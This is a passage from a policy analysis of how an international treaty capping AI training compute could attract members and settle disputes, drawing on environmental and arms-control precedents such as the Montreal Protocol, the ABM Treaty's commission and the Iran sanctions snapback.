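The finding on specificity is fragile. An undated earlier draft by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, also titled *Is There a ‘Depth versus Participation’ Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, estimated that numerical targets reduced ratifications by 12.6 percent, with a plausible range from a 37 percent fall to a 23 percent rise. The draft concluded that the evidence did not support the hypothesis. Another version, *On commitment levels and compliance mechanisms* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2010), did report the expected negative effect.

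The undated draft and the published article use nearly the same treaties (212 in the draft, 211 in the article) but different models. The draft's main model includes voting rules and regular meetings and splits dispute settlement into three types. The article's main model leaves out voting rules and meetings and treats dispute settlement as a single feature.

Neither text explains why the estimate changed. According to the article, adding unanimous voting and regular meetings did not change the main results, so those two variables are unlikely to be responsible. Other possible causes are majority voting, the treatment of dispute settlement, and revisions to the data. The two versions don't contradict each other, because their ranges overlap widely. But an effect that depends on such choices is a weak basis for telling negotiators to avoid numbers.

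The draft's results on dispute settlement were stronger than the published ones. Referring disputes to an outside body raised ratifications by 121 percent, and leaving the parties to find a solution raised them by 74 percent. Elaborate procedures again had no significant effect.

### Treaties that never came about

The data contain only treaties that negotiators concluded. If governments expect an exact duty to discourage other states from joining, they may soften it before the text is final, or abandon the talks. The American and Soviet plans of 1946 to abolish nuclear weapons would have been among the most demanding treaties ever written, but a dataset of security treaties would omit them because neither plan became a treaty.

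Bernauer and colleagues accept that this probably leads them to underestimate how much specific duties deter states. They doubt that it explains their results, because ratifications would not vary so widely if negotiators had adjusted every treaty to suit nearly everyone. They also found similar patterns among rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. These checks make it less likely that powerful states' influence over the text produced the results, but they cannot show what would have happened to the treaties that failed.

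In a later study of trade agreements, *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that states face a trade-off between breadth and depth when a large group of them makes its first agreement, because their preferences differ more. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. An AI treaty would be a first agreement, among governments that disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

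Whether a goal is legally binding also matters. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) examined goals that are exact and ambitious but not binding, such as the Paris accord's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It found such goals in 80 environmental treaties across eight policy areas. The goals could have changed what governments did in only two of those areas, acid rain in Europe and the ozone layer, and even there they mostly encouraged states that were already willing. An exact goal that isn't binding may therefore deter few states from joining a treaty, but it is also unlikely to achieve much.

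### From the environment to security

Environmental treaties are an imperfect guide to security treaties, because a rival that stays out of an arms treaty may make it worthless to the members, while a state that stays out of a wildlife convention rarely endangers them. Ratification counts do not show this difference. Bernauer and colleagues record 109 ratifications of the Kyoto Protocol, far more than the 64 their model predicts, but the United States never ratified it.

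The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the same problem in a more serious form. Its ban on nuclear explosions is about as precise as a treaty obligation can be, and more than 170 states have ratified it, most of which had no weapons to test. It still cannot enter into force until the United States, China and several other states ratify it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best counterexample to the idea that specific, demanding treaties attract few states. It bans a whole class of weapons, lists dangerous chemicals in detail and lets one party request a short-notice inspection of another's territory. It has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. However, by the time governments negotiated it in the early 1990s, most had come to see chemical weapons as having little military value, and few think that about advanced AI.

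States sometimes demand exact wording as a condition of joining a treaty, but they may stay out even after they get it. The United States asked for exact definitions during the Rome negotiations on the International Criminal Court's statute. The parties to the statute later adopted a detailed document setting out the elements of the crimes, but the United States still did not ratify the statute.

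### Who has joined the AI texts so far

The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest to testing vague wording in a binding AI treaty. It excludes national defence and gives each party considerable choice over how to deal with private companies. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* reports that all 46 Council members helped draft it, along with the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other states. China did not take part.

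The Council of Europe's AI convention had ten signatories on its opening day in September 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union (Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists all ten). Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). China is not among the signatories listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

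Ratification has been slower. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. The Dutch list shows no ratification by Andorra, Georgia, Iceland or Israel, which also signed on the first day, or by Canada or Japan, which signed in February 2025. The convention enters into force about three months after five ratifications, three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to the wiki article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

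Joining seems to have required little change from the European Union. When it ratified the convention, it referred to its AI Act and said that other existing laws may also help implement the convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* reproduces these declarations. The United States signed under the Biden administration, but the Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI, so ratification is unlikely.

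Declarations from international summits are easier to join because they are not binding. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that advanced AI could cause serious harm and promising in general terms to cooperate. A ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024 went further and referred to identifying thresholds at which the risks would become severe. The United States joined that statement, but China did not.

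That sequence fits the idea that more specific texts lose members, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, does not. Its statement was again general, and about 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The US vice-president warned against excessive regulation, while the UK refused partly because it thought the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance.

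The declarations on military AI show a similar mixture. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. China did not endorse a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, and neither country endorsed the text from a third conference, in A Coruña in February 2026. China has also not joined the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023.

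| Text | Binding on those that ratify | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, 2023 | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American political declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | No | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Yes | Signed | Did not sign |
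| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | No | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña text on military AI, 2026 | No | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Both governments endorsed only two of these eight texts, and both were general, non-binding and from 2023. Vague wording may have helped, but eight texts are too few to separate its effect from that of changes of government, growing rivalry or who organised the meeting. China, for example, did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. Yet two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use such weapons.

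That affirmation was fairly specific, and it required little change from either government, because neither was known to let a machine make the decision. By contrast, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid training that companies in both countries already do.

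## How many states an AI treaty needs and how to bring them in

For a limit on AI training, the number of parties matters less than coverage, meaning how many of the world's advanced chips, chip factories, skilled developers and leading AI companies are subject to the parties' laws. A treaty with two parties could therefore restrict more AI development than one with 150. The United States and China together have most of the chips, developers and companies, but not most of the factories, and a third country would need only a few thousand chips for a forbidden training run. A treaty between the two would therefore eventually have to bring in most other states.

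### What the United States and China would cover

In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. The Carnegie Endowment was still using the US figure in June 2026. The shares may have changed, because world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents (Stanford HAI, 2026). But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which includes data from November 2026, still puts the two countries far ahead of everyone else.

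Other measures give different results. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, but it measures electrical power and draws on data about who owns the chips. Counting buildings is even less useful because data centres vary so much in size. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest American one, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

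The table combines these estimates with what Scher and colleagues report about chipmaking and researchers.

| What a treaty needs to cover | Where it is | Would the United States and China cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity | About 75% in the United States, 15% in China | About 90% of it |
| Training of frontier models | Nearly all in the two countries, according to Poleg | Nearly all |
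| Companies that own the chips | Five American companies held 71% of capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI | Mostly |
| Factories for leading AI chips | Almost all belong to TSMC of Taiwan | Mostly not |
| Machines for making those chips | Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind | No |
| Researchers at leading AI companies | About 5,000 people, mostly in the two countries | Mostly, unless they move |

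Taiwan matters more to chipmaking than any other place, but it probably could not join the treaty, because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

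Even very high coverage might not be enough, because a single training run could be dangerous. In this respect an AI treaty differs from a climate treaty, which would be close to perfect if it covered 99.99 percent of emissions. If the parties' laws covered 99.99 percent of the world's computing capacity, the rest would still amount to about 1,700 H100s. Connected in one data centre and running at half speed, those chips would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

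### Starting with two states or a small club

Two governments can negotiate faster than two hundred, and reciprocity works best between two parties. The United States and China have already begun talks on AI. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, which would probably take a couple of years. The two governments could use that time to bring in all the other states.

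Countries that had no part in writing a treaty may refuse to join it later. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention is open to countries outside Europe, but India has never signed it and Brazil stayed out until 2022, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* also warns that rival groups could form, each without one of the two states that matter most. The United States and its allies might agree on rules for testing models, while China might lead a group of developing countries that care more about sharing AI's benefits.

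### Why nearly every state might have to join

If State B's company moved its training to State C, which had never joined the treaty, C could allow it without breaking any promise. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) expects developers to gravitate towards whichever country has the weakest rules. It gives no example of an AI company doing so, and few countries can yet power and equip a very large data centre, but more will soon be able to. Europe 2031 assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 percent of world capacity by 2031.

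States without frontier AI also have their own interests. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) argues that a few companies are making decisions that could endanger everyone, and that people who bear the risk should have a say. Poor countries may also miss the benefits. Only 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe. A government in that position might see a permanent American and Chinese cap as a way to stop others from catching up.

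Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of states adopt safety rules first, but would eventually apply them to every country. *Should AI Be Organized?* starts from China's July 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation and recommends giving every member an equal vote in the full assembly, so that developing countries have some leverage. Equal votes would add legitimacy, but the United States would be unlikely to let an assembly of nearly two hundred states set limits on its companies.

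### American and Chinese control with open membership

The MIRI draft is designed to combine the speed of a club with the reach of a universal treaty. Any number of states could join, but if the United States and China agreed, their Executive Council could amend the treaty for everyone. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve medium-sized training runs in every member country.

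In return, members could own and make AI chips under supervision, and the council's members would pay the regular budget. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two powers could attract nearly all other states, with sanctions available against those that resisted.

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty shows that states will accept unequal terms, since 191 have joined it even though it lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons. But an amendment to that treaty needs the support of a majority of its parties and binds only those that ratify it. The MIRI draft would let Washington and Beijing rewrite its terms without the other parties. France or India might accept a cap on training but refuse to give the two governments that power.

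The council could admit such countries, but the draft's consensus rule would give each new member a veto. Expanding the council from two members to six would make it more representative, but it would also let each of the four new members block a lower cap.

### General promises first, exact duties later

A *framework convention* is a general treaty that many states join before they negotiate exact duties. It sets a goal, imposes broad obligations and creates a regular conference of the parties. The parties then write the details into separate agreements, called protocols. Usually only parties to the framework convention can join a protocol, and they can choose not to.

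This approach worked well for the ozone layer. A convention in 1985 committed states mainly to research and cooperation, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set exact limits on the chemicals responsible. The two agreements took effect only about four months apart.

Villalobos and Maas point out that other protocols have taken much longer. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention, and the first biodiversity protocol ten years after its parent treaty. If the computation needed for a given level of AI ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 177,000 in eleven years. A training cap that took effect that late would probably be useless.

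Villalobos and Maas therefore prefer a hybrid treaty that sets exact duties where states already agree and leaves the rest to protocols. The treaty would list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. They cite as precedent the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for shipments and left liability to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

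The hybrid depends on finding something precise that states already agree on. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and a growing view that some systems should be off limits. But governments gave up very little by supporting those resolutions, and their support does not show that they would accept a specific number. Even if a deadline makes them negotiate, it cannot force them to agree on one.

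Cass-Beggs and colleagues would put safety first among the protocols and sort AI systems into four levels of risk:

- Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a national licence based on common standards.
- Systems with tolerable but higher risk could exist only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could build systems with unacceptable risk until safety methods improved.

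Most countries would have little to do under this scheme, because few of their companies would build anything in the upper levels. But the parties would have to agree on how to measure the risk, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave that to the best available science. A government could also join the parent treaty for the sake of its own reputation and never accept the safety protocol.

### Different duties and permitted deviations

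A treaty can set precise obligations that differ between states. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the restricted chemicals ten extra years to comply. This made joining easier, but China's production of some of those chemicals grew during the delay.

A ten-year delay on an AI training cap would do more damage, because it would create a group of countries where anyone could legally train a model forbidden elsewhere. Negotiators could more safely vary the deadlines for administrative duties. The MIRI draft gives every party 120 days to find and register its clusters of more than sixteen H100s. A poor country with few inspectors could have more time to set up its register, provided the cap applied from the first day.

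Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state may depart from an international civil aviation standard but must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference. *Should AI Be Organized?* credits this arrangement with the near-universal adoption of the standards. States also have a commercial reason to comply, because other states can refuse to recognise certificates for aircraft and crew that fall below the minimum standards.

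If an AI treaty allowed deviations from the cap, B could simply announce that it was training a larger model. Deviations might be tolerable in record-keeping at data centres. B could use its own format if it told the other parties, and A would at least know that the two sets of records were not directly comparable. But inspectors would have to learn several systems, and a company might hide a violation in the differences between them.

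### Benefits for members

India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until richer parties agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Their decisions fit Bernauer and colleagues' finding that treaties offering such help have far more members.

Under the Miotti text, parties promise only to work in good faith to share the benefits of safe AI. *Should AI Be Organized?* proposes a shared pool of computing power and a technology transfer fund financed by advanced members. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think governments are more likely to agree to share the gains, and to keep that promise, if they commit before the gains arrive. They cite the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to donating their profits above a very high level, such as 1 percent of world output.

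Besides costing money, assistance can spread the capability that a treaty is meant to restrict. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Members of an AI treaty could reduce this danger by offering computing time in monitored data centres instead of chips. The host could cut off a country that misused the computing time, but it could also do so over an unrelated dispute, so some governments would still want their own chips.

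### Trade limits on outsiders

Members can also use trade restrictions to press other countries to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than individual companies, as meeting common standards. Certified countries would not import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, or sell those countries specialised chips. Countries might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified, which would stop a member from profiting by trading with outsiders.

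The certification scheme would be less strict than the two draft treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the threshold proposed by Trager and colleagues as 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI and Miotti drafts set their cap at the same number, but under the certification scheme it would trigger regulation instead of a ban.

The Montreal Protocol is again the closest precedent, since it banned trade in the restricted chemicals with countries that had not joined. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for those chemicals. But in 1993 the parties decided it was not feasible to restrict goods made with the chemicals if the goods no longer contained them. Trager and colleagues' import ban would face the same problem, because a car designed with an uncertified AI system looks like any other car.

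Restricting chip exports is more promising, because a chip is a physical object and few companies can make one. The MIRI draft would normally allow chip sales to members and block sales to outsiders. Even members would need the whole council's agreement to buy chipmaking equipment, because otherwise a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

These controls would reduce chipmakers' sales, and some chips would still be smuggled past them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The controls would also need cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so enforcing them would require more states than agreeing on a cap would.

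### When the treaty takes effect

A government may hesitate to accept a cap before its rivals do. Entry-into-force rules make early ratification less risky, because a state does not have to comply until enough others have joined.

| Rule | Example | Who can prevent the treaty from starting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two ratifications | The Miotti text | Nobody, if two states want it | It may start without the states that matter |
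| Ratification by named states | The nuclear test-ban treaty, which names 44 | Any one of the 44 | It may never start |
| A share of the restricted activity | The Montreal Protocol | States with more than a third of consumption | The parties must agree on how to measure the share |

The test-ban treaty shows how badly the second rule can work. Its 44 named states all had nuclear reactors when governments negotiated it, so the list covered the countries most able to build a bomb. But it still lacks ratification from nine of them, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In Gilligan's model, a reluctant state joins because the treaty will otherwise fail, but that threat has not persuaded these nine.

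To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It did so in January 1989, as planned. The threshold kept a large group of small consumers from bringing the treaty into force alone, without letting any single country block it indefinitely. Because the negotiators used figures from a past year, no state could gain influence by raising its consumption.

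If an AI treaty used the same two-thirds share, the United States could meet the requirement by itself, because it has about 75 percent of capacity. Other countries could not meet it without the United States, but China would not be needed. To make both countries necessary, negotiators would have to set the share above 85 percent, because all countries except China have 85 percent between them. Under the estimate that gives China 11 percent, the share would have to be above 89 percent.

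A simpler rule would require ratification by the United States, China, and states with a share of the remaining capacity, for example half. This would give a veto only to the two states whose absence would ruin the treaty. It would not make either of them ratify, and each could still wait for the other. They could avoid waiting by agreeing to deposit their ratifications on the same day.

### How numbers change inspections

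The INF Treaty had only two sides, so each could send its own inspectors to the other. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked the trucks leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An AI treaty with a hundred parties would have 9,900 possible pairings of an inspecting state with a host.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, and international institutions supplied the inspectors in 4.9 percent. In multilateral treaties, international institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases.

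Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a neutral body solves the problem of coordinating so many inspections, and that an accused state finds it harder to dismiss such a body's conclusions as politically motivated. The percentages alone do not establish either explanation. The bilateral cases come largely from American and Soviet agreements, and more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors. Still, a ten-fold difference is large, and the problem of coordinating inspections would arise with AI as well.

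Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties did. The IAEA, for example, leaves cameras and seals at declared nuclear facilities. An AI inspectorate could watch data centres continuously and send people when something looked wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger some inspections automatically, because states rarely ask for a formal challenge inspection of a country with a powerful protector.

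An independent inspectorate would struggle to hire. International weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years. An AI agency with the same rule would lose trained inspectors to the companies they had inspected.

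Large states would probably keep gathering their own intelligence whatever the agency did. In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses that protect such monitoring from interference are in bilateral treaties, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that including such a clause in a multilateral AI treaty would be novel. But Scher and colleagues find similar language in the nuclear test-ban treaty, so negotiators could copy from a multilateral treaty, though it has never taken effect.

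The MIRI draft would use both kinds of inspection, but only the United States and China would have a right to everything its technical body learned. If one of them accused the other, the dozens of smaller parties might have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence.

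## The ways to settle disputes between parties to a treaty

No state has to bring a dispute before a court or an arbitrator unless it has agreed to do so. The UN Charter requires governments to settle their disputes peacefully but lets them choose how. The table lists the main methods, starting with those that leave the parties most control. The order is rough because a permanent member of the Security Council gives up very little control to it, while other states may give up a great deal.

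| Method | Who decides | Does the result bind? | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties | Only if they agree that it does | Either party |
| Mediation | The parties, with an outsider's help | Only if they agree that it does | Either party |
| Standing bilateral commission | Delegates of both parties | Only if both agree | Either party |
| A treaty's political organ | Member states, usually by vote | In part | A large enough group of members |
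| UN Security Council | Fifteen states | Yes, when it uses its binding powers | Any of five permanent members |
| Arbitration | Arbitrators, usually chosen by the parties | Yes | A state that has not consented |
| International Court of Justice | Fifteen judges | Yes | A state that has not consented |
| World Trade Organization panels | Trade experts, then appeal judges | Yes, once members adopt the report | Since 2019, a loser that appeals |

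A binding result is one that the loser has a legal duty to carry out, though it may still refuse.

### Negotiation and mediation

In a negotiation the parties decide everything themselves. They can talk in private and trade concessions on matters outside the treaty, but they may never reach an agreement. Norway and the Soviet Union began discussing their Barents Sea boundary in 1970, but Norway and Russia did not sign a treaty dividing the disputed area until 2010.

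A mediator helps the parties talk and may propose terms, which either party can reject. Mediation settled a dispute between Argentina and Chile after a binding award had failed to. In 1977 arbitrators awarded Chile three islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. Argentina had agreed to be bound by the award but declared it void, and in December 1978 it came within hours of invading. Pope John Paul II then offered to mediate. It took six years and the fall of Argentina's military government before the two countries signed a treaty in 1984. Chile kept the islands, and Argentina gained rights in the surrounding sea.

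States can also ask outsiders to establish only the facts. In 1904 Russian warships in the North Sea fired on British fishing boats, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia came close to war, but agreed to let a commission of five admirals investigate. The admirals found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation.

China has recently promoted mediation as an alternative to courts. In May 2025, it and 32 other countries signed a convention to create the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, which Beijing describes as the first intergovernmental legal body devoted entirely to mediation (JURIST, *China establishes international mediation organization for alternative dispute resolution*). By the organization's first anniversary in October 2026, 48 states had signed or acceded to the convention and 18 were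 full parties (Xinhua, *Hong Kong-based IOMed marks 1st anniversary*, 2026). The United States has not joined. In September 2026, when there were 16 full parties, all of them took part in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme (RTHK, 2026).

The organisation can mediate between states, but its first settlement was between a Chinese and a Singaporean company over a ship charter. Its secretary-general, Teresa Cheng, could disclose few details because mediation is confidential, according to The Standard's *HK mediation body sets sights on space economy*. *Hong Kong-based mediation body adds at least 1 more successful case* (Lin, 2026) reports a further success by July. This record provides little evidence of how the organisation would handle a security dispute between governments. Confidentiality might encourage a government to reveal sensitive evidence, but it would also leave a treaty's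 other parties unsure what had happened.

### A standing bilateral commission

Two governments that expect repeated disagreements can set up a permanent commission to discuss them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, created the Standing Consultative Commission. Delegates from both countries met in private at least twice a year. They could clarify the treaty and resolve complaints, but only if both sides agreed.

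The commission dealt well with some technical complaints. In the 1970s the United States objected that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar during missile tests, which might have helped it build a missile defence that the treaty banned. The Soviet Union soon stopped, and the delegates later agreed on more precise rules for such tests.

They had less success with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres inside the border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with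 radars in Greenland and Britain.

Neither side could outvote the other, and the dispute lasted six years. In 1987 the Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished building. The following year the United States warned that it might declare a material breach. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle the radar. A month later he publicly admitted that it had violated the treaty.

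The Soviet government gave way mainly because it had come to want better relations and new arms treaties. The commission helped by keeping the complaint open without forcing either side to abandon the treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the commission for the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) also helped resolve disputes. But a commission cannot function if one party stays away. In January 2023 the United States reported that Russia had not attended a session of the New START commission since October 2021.

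### A treaty's political organ and challenge inspections

A treaty with many parties can let a council or conference of members decide complaints. The accused state then usually has no veto, but the governments that judge it have their own alliances and interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has a 41-member Executive Council, and the convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

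Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can ask the OPCW for a *challenge inspection* of any place in another party's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it within twelve hours. No party has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997.

One reason is that a government could make a serious public accusation and the inspectors could then find nothing. The accused state gets at least twelve hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can take another 108 hours to let them into the site, so it has five days to move or clean equipment. It may also cover sensitive items that it says are unrelated to chemical weapons. If the inspectors leave without evidence, the accused state will claim that they have cleared it.

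The accuser must also explain its suspicions, which may expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. The accused state could respond by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's sensitive laboratories. Governments also have less confrontational options, such as asking for clarification or requesting technical help from the OPCW, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning. The longer states go without requesting an inspection, the more hostile the first request will seem.

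Andersson Sundén and colleagues give great-power protection as the reason for this caution. That helps to explain why governments were cautious about Syria, which Russia supported, but not why they have never challenged a country without such a protector. New START avoided much of the problem by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections, so an American request to visit a Russian missile base was routine rather than an accusation.

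Syria also shows that a treaty's political organ can reach a finding without a challenge inspection, but may not be able to make the state comply. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW into who had used chemical weapons there. The convention's parties responded in 2018 by voting 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the OPCW identify those responsible itself. The OPCW concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out several attacks, and in 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights. The government still did not account fully for its weapons, and cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

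### The Security Council and the snapback

A treaty body that cannot make a state comply may refer the case to the UN Security Council. For example, the IAEA's board of 35 governments can report a state that breaks its nuclear safeguards, and the council can then impose binding sanctions. Sanctions need nine of the council's fifteen votes, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto them, so any of these five can protect itself and its allies.

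The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way to restore UN Security Council sanctions that no permanent member could block. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the council lifted its sanctions. Reimposing them would normally have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Under the *snapback* procedure, a complaint from any state participating in the agreement started a thirty-day period in which the council had to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. If that vote failed, even because of a veto, the old sanctions returned automatically.

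The complaint was supposed to go first to a joint commission of the participants, which had fifteen days to resolve it. Either side could then refer it to foreign ministers or to a three-member advisory board, whose opinion would not be binding. If the complaining state was still dissatisfied, it could go to the council, and that state alone judged whether Iran's violation was significant enough to justify this.

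The United States left the agreement in 2018. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept to the limits at first, which IAEA reports confirmed, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. In August 2020 the United States tried to start the snapback. Thirteen of the council's fifteen members objected that the United States could no longer use it after leaving the agreement, and the council took no action.

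Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, started the procedure on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes in September, so the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China called the step legally void and rejected any duty to apply them. The procedure had kept a veto from blocking the sanctions' return, but the council still depended on governments to carry out its decision. The 2020 attempt also showed that the text did not say who would decide whether a state was still a participant.

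### Arbitration

In arbitration, the parties submit their dispute to a tribunal and accept its award as binding. Each side traditionally appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. States can agree to arbitrate after a dispute has begun or commit to it in advance in a treaty.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea commits its parties in advance to binding dispute settlement, with some exceptions. In 2013 the Philippines used it to challenge China's claims to resources across most of the South China Sea. China refused to take part, but the case went ahead. The Philippines chose one of the five arbitrators, and the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed the other four.

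In 2006, China had excluded disputes over sea boundaries and military activities from binding settlement. The Philippines therefore asked what rights the convention allowed a state to claim, rather than who owned the islands or where the boundary lay. The tribunal declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal because it considered this a military activity. In July 2016 it decided most of the rest in favour of the Philippines. It held that China's claim to historic rights to resources had no legal basis where it went beyond the convention, and that China had interfered with Philippine fishing and damaged coral reefs.

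China called the award null and void and did not give up its claims. Its coast guard has since blocked and rammed Philippine vessels. Other governments can cite the award's legal finding, but the award has not made China change its policy.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had a much better record. The two countries created it in 1981 to settle claims left over from the Iranian revolution and the American hostage crisis. Each country appointed three of its nine judges, and those six chose the other three. The tribunal received about 3,900 claims and had resolved nearly all of them by 2004, according to *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005). American claimants won more than $2 billion and Iranian claimants about $1 billion.

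The tribunal succeeded even though Iran and the United States were bitter enemies, partly because some of Iran's frozen money went into an account at a foreign bank, which paid successful American claimants directly. Iran did not have to decide after each loss whether to pay. But setting money aside in advance is easier than arranging for a state to give up territory or a weapons programme.

### The International Court of Justice

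The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the court's fifteen judges to nine-year terms and can re-elect them. A state without a judge of its own nationality may appoint one for its case. The court can hear a dispute if both states bring it by special agreement, if a treaty gives the court jurisdiction, or if both states have made general declarations accepting its *compulsory jurisdiction*. Despite the name, states choose whether to make these declarations and can attach conditions to them.

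Nicaragua relied on such declarations in 1984, when it sued the United States for mining its harbours and supporting the Contra rebels. Three days before the filing, the American government had announced that its acceptance would no longer cover disputes in Central America. The court held that the announcement came too late, because the United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice. The United States then withdrew from the case and gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction altogether.

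In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Nicaragua, that the United States had broken international law. The UN Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, but the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after an election brought in a government friendlier to the United States.

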